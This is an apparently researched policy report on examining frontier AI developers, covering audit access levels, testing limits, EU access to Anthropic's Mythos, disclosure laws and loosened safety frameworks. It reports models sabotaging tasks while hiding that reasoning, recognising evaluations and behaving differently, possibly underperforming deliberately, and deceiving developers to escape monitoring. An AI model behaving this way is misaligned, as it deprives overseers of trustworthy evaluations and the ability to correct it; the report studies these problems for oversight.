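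None of the four assessors has published a report from these pilots, so it is too early to say whether the pilots will change how OpenAI manages risk. Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined. The two organisations plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not yet settled its terms.

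## What can an examination of an AI developer reveal, and what does it miss?

An examination can show whether an AI developer followed its own safety procedures, and it can find particular flaws in a model or its safeguards. It can't prove that a model is safe. How much examiners learn depends heavily on their access. Even with very good access, a model can pass hundreds of tests and still fail thousands of times once the public starts using it.

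### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels that show what an auditor can conclude from each kind of access. They had private auditors in mind, but officials with the same access would face the same limits.

| Level | Typical access | Time and rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, its reasoning text, the option to switch off some filters, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models |
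| 2, moderate | Some access to the model's internals, removal of all safeguards, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, and interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in anything the auditors didn't sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud |
| 3, high | Every model, including its weights, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that relies on compromised monitoring or hardware |
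| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records across all hardware, several independent teams, and unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. The paper forecast in January 2026 that level 2 would become practical by the middle of that year, level 3 in early 2027 at the earliest, and level 4 in late 2027. All three dates depended on investment in better methods.

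An auditor's conclusions should be no broader than its access supports. At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, an auditor might report that it repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Both statements would still be true even if the company had a second, more dangerous model.

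### Choosing what to examine

Officials begin by deciding which models, teams and decisions to examine. Developers have many models at once, including research versions, customer-specific versions, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. For the invented developer with a release three weeks away, the obvious choice is the model it is about to release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can assess a flagship product correctly and still miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company.

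Officials therefore need a list of the company's models and where each one runs. Because the company writes the list, they also need a way to check it, such as records of how the company used its AI chips. If the chips ran for 10 million hours in a quarter and the listed models account for 8 million, officials should ask about the other 2 million. This accounting is technically difficult, and auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take much of it on trust.

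A model can become more dangerous when the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter, even if its weights stay the same. Officials therefore need to confirm that the configuration they examine is the one customers or employees use.

### Models that never leave the company

A test just before public release comes too late if the developer already uses the model internally. For example, a developer might finish training a model in March, let 500 engineers use it from April, and plan to release it in July. By the time officials test it in June, the engineers will have used it on the company's code for two months, perhaps including the code that trains its successor. If the company cancels the release before the test, officials might never test the model.

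With continuing access, officials could find out in April that the engineers had started using the model, and ask what it was allowed to do and who was reading its logs. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing governance once or twice a year, examining training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and using automated monitoring for things that can change at any time, such as a filter's settings. The EU's small AI safety unit may not have enough staff to follow up on the alerts from such monitoring.

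Whether EU law covers models at this stage is also disputed. *The New Indian Express* reports in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, say current rules do not cover research, testing or development. The Commission replies that it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Even if the Commission is right, officials might be able to act only after a model escapes and affects Europe, which is a much narrower power than a right to monitor routine internal use.

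### Checking the management

An examiner can use a developer's documents to reconstruct how it made a decision. Useful documents include the safety framework, test plans and logs, the release checklist, and any records of staff raising concerns with their superiors. An outsider who can only query the model sees none of these.

Suppose the framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks. The logs show that staff ran the test three times, with scores of 41%, 46% and 53%, but the company reported only the 46% in its system card. It may have had an innocent reason to exclude the third run, such as a technical fault, but the examiner should ask who made that decision and when. If the company also raised the threshold from 50% to 60% two days after the third run, it technically complied with its framework but avoided the safeguards that the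 53% score would have triggered.

An examiner next needs to establish who can overrule the safety staff. Schuett describes the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The first line provides the company's products and is ultimately responsible for managing their risks. The second line offers expertise and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, checks both. At an AI developer, the research and product teams would be the first line and the safety team would largely be the second.

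An examiner can check whether the safety staff ever change what the teams building and releasing models do. If the head of safety objected to three of the last ten releases and all three went ahead unaltered, the right to object had little effect. A record with no objections is harder to interpret, because the releases may have been safe or the safety staff may have given up objecting.

Interviews can help distinguish these cases. The examiner might ask an engineer, a safety researcher and a product manager separately what would happen if a dangerous result arrived the day before a launch. If they name three different people who could stop the launch, the company probably doesn't have a working procedure. But employees may be afraid to speak, or their managers may have told them what to say.

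A company may also refuse to hand over a document. Brundage and colleagues argue that if the company has no adequate reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do. Otherwise the company would benefit from withholding its worst records.

### Testing the model

By querying the finished product, an examiner can learn what an ordinary user could get from it. But if the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the examiner can't tell whether it lacks the ability or a safeguard is blocking it. Testing a version without safeguards can distinguish between the two. It also shows how much harm the model could do if someone got past the safeguards or stole the weights.

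An examiner who reads a model's reasoning text can find behaviour that the model leaves out of its answers. According to the trade publication Forkast, when GPT-5.6 Sol carried on with sabotage in tests, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it 76% of the time.

With access to the weights, examiners can train the model further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. They can also study the model's internal activity for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. With access to internal logs, they can repeat a sample of the company's tests and check whether the company ran them as it claimed.

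Better access won't help much if the testers are unskilled or in a hurry. A model that succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts will usually fail if testers try once, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. An attacker who can recognise a working result needs only one success. Better tools and prompts could also raise the 5% success rate, so a low score may show only that the testers did not try hard enough.

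Tests also become less informative as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol already completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in most of its attempts. If its successor succeeded every time, the score would no longer show how much stronger the new model was or how it would perform against a harder target. Examiners would then need a new test, which would take time to build and have no earlier results for comparison.

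### What 300 clean runs leave open

If a model fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If testers see no failures in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, they can therefore be confident only that the rate is below about 1%. A model that failed 1% of the time would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. Testers would need about 3 million clean runs to be equally confident that the rate was below one in a million.

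The 300 runs may also provide less evidence than they seem to. If the testers ran 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit rises to about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers look for the unusual requests that make a model fail.

Testers can also search for failures, as UK AISI does when it attacks safeguards. This finds rare flaws much better than running typical tasks. But if the search finds nothing, testers have no simple formula for estimating how many flaws remain, because the estimate depends on how good the searchers were.

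Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations to explain that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers can miss misbehaviour even over many runs if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers would see misbehaviour in 0.2% of runs, and they would have about a 55% chance of seeing none in 300 runs. If the model couldn't recognise tests, that chance would be about 0.2%.

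*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older models.

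These scores measure what a model can do when asked. A model might have the ability but not use it during a test, or might use it and behave no differently. The choice of transcripts also affects the scores. Models generally judged real conversations more convincing when a Claude model had taken part, so a study with the wrong mix of companies in its transcripts could rank the models in the wrong order.

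Some models mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming (secretly working against its developer's wishes). They also cite Anthropic's report that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. The true rate of recognition could be higher, because a model may notice a test without writing this down.

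A model's ability to recognise tests has already limited what an outside evaluator could conclude. Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, receiving one early version on 24 January and another on 26 January, according to the system card Anthropic (2026) published in February, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments, according to another passage of the card quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. Apollo was right to treat the test as inconclusive, because reporting a pass would have given false reassurance.

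Examiners can try to make their tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. UK AISI built its simulation on Anthropic's open-source testing software and reports that its additions substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. It also ran the simulation with summaries of tasks from its staff's real use of a coding agent, which helps to show whether the task or the artificial setting makes a model suspicious.

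Several studies that Li and colleagues cite found that suppressing or strengthening the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed how safely models behaved. An examiner with access to a model's internals could use this method to check whether the model's good behaviour depends on those signals.

Logs of a model's real work inside the company avoid much of the difficulty, since the model was not being tested when it did the work. However, they record only past behavior, so an examiner can't learn from them how the model would respond to an opportunity to misbehave that it has not yet encountered.

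### Findings, correction and retest

At the end of the examination, the company should be able to correct factual errors in the draft findings but not negotiate the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest recording the company's objections so readers can see how the auditors dealt with them. The report should also state its level of assurance and what it left out, including anything the company refused to show the auditors.

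A finding should be specific enough to check. For example, an examiner might find that the company released a model on 4 May after a test result exceeded its threshold, and that nobody with the authority to grant an exception had recorded one. The company could then change its release system to block each release until a named person confirms the test result or signs an exception.

For the retest, officials need access to the corrected version and should use attacks the company hasn't seen. Suppose 12 of 200 attacks succeeded before a repair and 2 of 200 new ones succeed afterwards. Luck is very unlikely to explain the improvement, but officials still need to confirm that the new attacks were as difficult as the old ones. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep test questions or train on them without permission. They also suggest hiding distinctive markers in the tests,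 which could later reveal whether a model had learned from the tests.

A change in management takes longer to check because a new release procedure may look fine until a test result threatens a launch. Officials should return after the next time this happens and see whether anyone used the power to stop the launch. For each earlier finding, they should also ask for evidence that the company corrected the problem and find out who agreed to close the finding. Otherwise, unresolved findings may accumulate, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank.

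### Keeping the examiners' access secure

An examiner who can copy a model's weights could leak them, or a hacker could steal them from the examiner's computer. Examiners who visit several developers might also carry one company's secrets to another. Test questions can also be dangerous, since a good test of knowledge about biological weapons may contain some of that knowledge.

Most of these risks can be managed without denying examiners access. Examiners can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and the model weights can stay on the company's machines. Brundage and colleagues also suggest dividing sensitive information among examiners so that no one sees all of it. In mergers, "clean teams" already review confidential information and stay out of any decision where knowing it would create a conflict of interest.

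A company that hosts a test of its model may be able to see the questions, and could then prepare its next model for them. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip, might solve this by keeping each side's information hidden from the other. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

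The European Commission can make a provider switch off logging, which addresses the same problem, but logs can also help the company notice a theft. A sensible compromise would be to hide the officials' questions and the model's answers while still recording any attempt to copy the weights. The Commission must assess outside experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and the experts must maintain those arrangements throughout the appointment.

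### The Commission's long wait for Mythos

The European Commission's attempt to test Anthropic's Mythos shows that a regulator may be able to examine very little when it needs the company's consent. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of the model to a small group of vetted organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. UK AISI had tested the model before the launch, but the Commission had no access.

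By May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. But OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for Mythos. He also didn't explain how officials would keep such a model secure, which a developer could reasonably want to know.

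In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, but the two sides spent months negotiating the terms. One issue was how much access Anthropic might have to European systems while ENISA used the model, according to the Romanian news report *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* from Mediafax. In June the US government's restrictions on foreign users complicated the talks further.

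ENISA finally received Mythos 5 in September. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the access did not include the newer Mythos 5.1. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the agency was also testing GPT-6 Astra. By October it was testing how well models from the French company Mistral could find, repair and exploit software flaws, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026).

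The Commission's legal power to conduct evaluations has improved more than its practical ability to do so. It can now demand access for an evaluation, whereas in the spring it had to rely on the provider's voluntary cooperation. The detailed rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's regulation, officials can set a deadline and specify the technical conditions, and the provider may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

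However, ENISA got access to Mythos through negotiation, and testing a model's hacking ability reveals little about how Anthropic decides what to release. The American restrictions could also return. An EU official told AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that a similar delay could happen again. If the US government barred a developer from giving foreign officials access to a model, the developer might have to choose between breaking American law and risking a European fine.

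## Is disclosure enough?

Disclosure requirements alone are probably not enough to make frontier AI developers manage risk well. They are cheap, and a study of American workplaces found that publicity about one employer's violations led others nearby to improve. But in those cases government inspectors had established the facts, whereas AI developers mostly write their own disclosures. Many of the people a catastrophe would harm are also not the developers' customers.

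### How publication is meant to work

A disclosure requirement obliges a company to publish information, or to report it in a fixed form. Publication works by prompting readers to act. Customers may switch to a competitor, investors may sell their shares, and employees may leave or go to the authorities. A court may hold the company to what it published, and voters may demand a stricter law. A company that expects these reactions has a reason to fix problems before it has to publish them.

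The hypothetical developer with a turnover of $40 billion could gain $200 million by skipping tests. Suppose it had to announce that it had skipped them, and customers who account for 2% of its sales left. It would lose $800 million in revenue. Even if it saved half of that in costs, it would lose $400 million in profit, twice what it gained by skipping the tests, without any official imposing a fine.

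For disclosure to be enough, the published information has to be true, and readers have to be able to understand it and compare it with what other companies publish. They also need a way to act on it and a reason to care, usually that they bear the risk themselves. A law firm that buys an AI assistant cares whether it leaks clients' documents. But the firm loses very little if the same model makes it slightly easier for a stranger to build a weapon, and it may even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

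Some readers are better placed than customers to act on disclosures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that regulators could use public assessments to find gaps in the law, and investors could use them to judge a developer's risk exposure. State officials have already reacted to published information. In August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) released a letter from several states to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. The letter cited news reports and Hugging Face's technical report. However, this information came from journalists and the victim, not from disclosures required by law.

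### What developers have to publish

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

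The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, security and internal use, but it doesn't set the thresholds. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that this is typical of enacted state laws, which are modest and mirror what the industry already does.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). One important difference is that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, can write detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The EU's code of practice relies less on publication. Companies that sign it send their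 full frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, and the public may see only summaries.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Safety framework; risk summaries for each new model | Similar to California | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| **For officials only** | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Incident reports | Full framework and model reports |
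| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | None under the code itself; 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act |

The figure for the New York fine comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), which predates the signing of the final version.

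California's definition of an incident is very narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone is injured or killed. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law. OpenAI disclosed its role anyway. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company then asked the state to add rules to SB 53.

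### How fully developers comply

No one has measured compliance with these laws systematically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, found that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks were still limited. It attributes this partly to scarce public information and a lack of standardised audits.

Scores on a broader measure of openness have fallen, but this is weak evidence that any particular developer became more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), this edition made several criteria harder and scored some companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, for the first time. The index also covers subjects unrelated to catastrophic risk,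 and this edition came out before SB 53 took effect, so the fall is no evidence about whether the law works.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was in compliance and that the relevant wording in its framework was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Fortune.

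Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare the release with. But it can't bring a case itself, because only the attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty is also small, since $1 million is about 13 minutes of sales for a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion. California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, is weaker still. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that there is no clear way to enforce it and that penalties under the state's unfair competition law are at most $2,500 per violation.

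### Are safety frameworks getting looser?

When companies have rewritten existing commitments in their safety frameworks, they have mostly loosened them, although they have also added many new ones. The best measurement is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies. It found 306 material changes to existing commitments, such as a higher threshold, a narrower scope, or "may" in place of "will". Of these, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section.

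The table shows five of the revisions. The last column counts changes, including additions, that a reader could not fully identify from the company's account of the revision.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 58 of 86 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 24 of 42 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 13 of 27 |
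| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 54 of 81 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

Anthropic's version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was the largest of the twelve revisions. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, even if its competitors carried on. It dropped that promise and separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It explained these changes openly, arguing that the new commitments were more realistic but still difficult. It also made new commitments, including to report regularly on risk.

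Anthropic's explanation ran to about 14,000 words but omitted some of the changes. It didn't mention that version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's promise, made in the old policy, to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also moved its plans for security audits to a separate compliance document without telling readers where to find them.

Zhu's 75% figure excludes 173 additions, many of which may have made frameworks stricter. If we include them, a little under half of all material changes loosened, removed or moved something. The counts also give every change equal weight, although the promise to pause surely mattered more than most. Zhu classed a change as weaker if it loosened a commitment in one respect and tightened it in another. Without those cases, the 75% falls to 70%. He also used Claude models for the first round of coding and for the checks, and no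 second person coded the changes independently.

Companies described weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones. Readers could not fully identify 70% of the weakened commitments from the companies' accounts, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Most of this gap came from vague descriptions rather than omissions, because the accounts left out similar shares of both (33% of weakened commitments and 30% of strengthened ones were not mentioned even in general terms).

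SB 53 was supposed to help with this by requiring large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification to their frameworks. Zhu found 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 revision and no explanation for any of them. That doesn't prove a violation, because the law doesn't define "material modification" and concerns the framework as a whole, while Zhu judged individual commitments. The EU code calls for a changelog stating how and why a framework changed, but a company can satisfy this in general terms. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information with almost no extra work, and Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for version 3.0.

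SB 53 may also encourage companies to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks but not for writing weak ones. There is little sign of this so far. Weakened, removed or moved commitments made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments before the law took effect and 72% afterwards. There were few revisions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What happened when banks had to publish

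Under Pillar 3 of the international Basel rules, banks have had to publish far more than AI developers, so that investors and large depositors will demand better terms from risky banks. But the published figures have often been hard to use. One of them is value at risk, a loss that a bank should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks. Losses should have exceeded the published figures on about 74 days, but did so on only two. The banks' figures were too cautious by different amounts, so a reader could not safely use them to rank the banks.

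Banks can report different capital ratios for identical assets. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Some outlying banks' judgments differed enough to move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as 2 percentage points. A reader comparing one bank at 8% with another at 12% might therefore conclude that the second was safer, even though their loans were the same.

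Readers may also react too late. Silicon Valley Bank's accounts for 2022 showed how far the market value of its bonds had fallen, but few depositors reacted until the bank announced a loss in March 2023. They then withdrew their money too quickly for the managers to fix anything.

Bank stress tests show that how much investors learn from disclosure depends heavily on who produces the information. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published results for each of the 19 largest American banks and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion in capital. Investors had little reason to think the officials were being lenient, and the Treasury had promised to provide any capital the banks couldn't raise. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) found that investors had already worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Europe's test in July 2010 was much less convincing. Only 7 of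 91 banks failed, with a total shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the country needed an international rescue because of its banks' losses.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The strongest evidence for publicity comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. In 2009 it began issuing press releases about employers whose fines for safety violations exceeded a cutoff, typically $40,000. Employers fined just above the cutoff are probably much like those fined just below it, so *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares what happened around the two groups.

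After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that the agency would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. The agency would still need inspectors, because every press release began with an inspection.

The conditions for disclosure were unusually good, because officials had established the facts and a large fine is easy to understand. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers mainly feared the reactions of their own workers, who bore the risk and could complain, organise or leave. An AI developer's staff have similar power, and their skills are scarce. But they may not bear much more of the risk than anyone else, and many own shares that would lose value if the company delayed a launch.

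### The case for relying on disclosure

Requiring disclosure costs a government very little. California needs lawyers to enforce the law and an office to receive reports, but not dozens of specialists who could earn far more at the companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it similarly praised the flexibility the law gives developers to choose their safety measures.

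Disclosure also gives officials little discretion to abuse. They can check whether a company has published a framework without deciding whether they like it. A company that might win over a small team of examiners can't win over every journalist, academic and competitor. For example, Zhu, a university researcher, needed no one's permission to document how companies had loosened their commitments.

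Disclosure can also provide the evidence for stronger rules later. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes this as the main purpose of SB 53. A government that acts too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected, so it first makes companies reveal what they know. But the report also says California must strengthen outside assessment and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

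The arguments for relying on disclosure are strongest when the people who read it can protect themselves. They are much weaker for biological weapons or an AI agent that escapes human control, because the victims may never have used the product and can't avoid the risk by reading about it. Voters can push for laws to protect them, but legislation is slow, and the next model may be only months away.

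The company also controls most of the evidence. It decides which tests to run and when to stop, so a truthful summary can still mislead. For example, a developer that tests a model for two days and finds no problems can truthfully report that it found none. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security information, which is often sensible, but readers can't tell whether a particular redaction was justified.

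### Why some information should stay private

Audits can make disclosures more credible because an auditor can check a system card against the company's logs and publicly confirm it. California took a first step with SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. According to Mondaq, the laws regulate who may audit AI but don't require developers to have an audit.

Publication also holds auditors and officials accountable. If UK AISI publishes its methods and an independent team later breaks a safeguard that UK AISI considered strong, everyone can see the mistake. Outsiders can't check CAISI's unpublished assessments this way.

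American banking offers some evidence of how publicity affects supervisors. Since 1989, bank supervisors have had to publish their formal enforcement orders. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) found that supervisors then issued more orders and intervened sooner, particularly where more people read newspapers. But they also relied more on signals the public could already see, and their orders contained more standard wording. Uninsured deposits fell at the banks named in the orders. The change came during the savings bank crisis, which might have made supervisors stricter anyway, though the paper tries to account for this.

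Publicity therefore seems to make supervisors act but gives them a reason to avoid the soft information that makes supervision valuable. It may also make companies less candid, because an engineer who expects an examiner's notes to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit will probably say less and write less down. A US appeals court accepted this reasoning in 1992, explaining that bank supervision depends on open communication between banks and their regulators. The argument is plausible, but banks have an interest in making it, and I know of no good measurement of how much publicity reduces candour.

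Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near-misses from American pilots and other aviation workers. It removes their names before it publishes anything, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish them. NASA has received more than two million reports. This suggests that people will admit mistakes if it's safe, although we can't know how many they would have reported without the protection.

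SB 53 takes a similar approach. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. But it is harder to keep a handful of developers anonymous than hundreds of thousands of pilots. If the report describes an incident involving a swarm of agents, readers will probably guess the company, so officials may leave out useful details.

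For models used only inside a company, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes general summaries for the public, redacted reports, and secure audits of the sensitive details. Supervisors could also compromise on timing by keeping a finding private while the developer repairs the fault, then publishing a short description of the problem and how long the repair took. If the developer missed the repair deadline, supervisors could publish the finding anyway, leaving out details that would help an attacker. This rule would have revealed some of SVB's overdue findings, but it might have started the run on the bank sooner. An AI developer has no depositors who could bring it down in a day, so its supervisors could publish more.

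## Could AI developers face something like a capital requirement?

AI developers could face rules modelled on bank capital requirements, but such rules would probably depend on supervision rather than replace it. The best-developed idea is compulsory insurance, which has long been used in nuclear power. Proposals to make developers keep safety margins, or reserve computing power and staff for safety, are much less developed, partly because nobody can measure an AI model's risk as well as a bank can measure its assets.

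### How bank capital works

A bank funds its loans partly with money it owes to depositors and other lenders, and partly with its owners' money, called equity or capital. A capital requirement sets a minimum for this ratio:

capital ratio = owners' equity ÷ risk-weighted assets

Regulators give each type of asset a weight that reflects how risky they think it is. If the minimum ratio is 8%, a bank needs $8 of equity for a $100 loan with a weight of 100%, and $4 for one with a weight of 50%.

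A bank's equity absorbs its losses. If a bank with $100 of loans and $8 of equity loses $5, its owners still have $3 and its depositors lose nothing. If it had started with only $3 of equity, depositors or the public insurance fund would have to cover the other $2.

Equity also gives the owners more to lose. Suppose the bank can make a bet that is equally likely to gain $6 or lose $10, for an average loss of $2. Owners with only $2 of equity would gain $6 or lose $2, so the bet is attractive to them. Owners with $8 of equity would gain $6 or lose $8, so they should refuse.

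### What the ratio misses

Regulators can't observe a bank's risk of failure, so they use capital as a proxy. According to Tarullo, they base the risk weight for each type of asset mainly on its past performance. A bank can therefore meet the requirement while taking more risk than regulators intended.

The banks that shortened their credit lines to just under a year did this. Lines of more than a year had a weight of 50%. At a minimum ratio of 8%, a $100 million line lasting 13 months would therefore need $4 million of equity, while one lasting 364 days would need none. The public couldn't see the change, but two supervisors at the New York Federal Reserve saw and reported it.

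The weights are also accurate only if banks lend competently. If a bank doesn't check whether borrowers can repay, its mortgages are riskier than their weight implies, but they look the same in its published accounts. Supervisors can read the loan files. Tarullo therefore sees supervision as a way to catch what the substitutes miss.

A simpler rule, the leverage ratio, compares equity with total assets and ignores risk, so a bank gains nothing under it by moving an asset into a category with a lower risk weight. But the rule requires as much equity for a short-term government bill as for an unsecured loan to a new business, so a bank has some reason to choose the loan, which pays more interest. Tarullo says most regulators consider the leverage ratio a useful backup but not a good main rule.

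### Strict liability

An AI developer might also take more care if it had more to lose. Strict liability would make it pay for harm it causes even if it wasn't negligent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would apply this rule to catastrophic harm from frontier models. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the company has access to the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller businesses.

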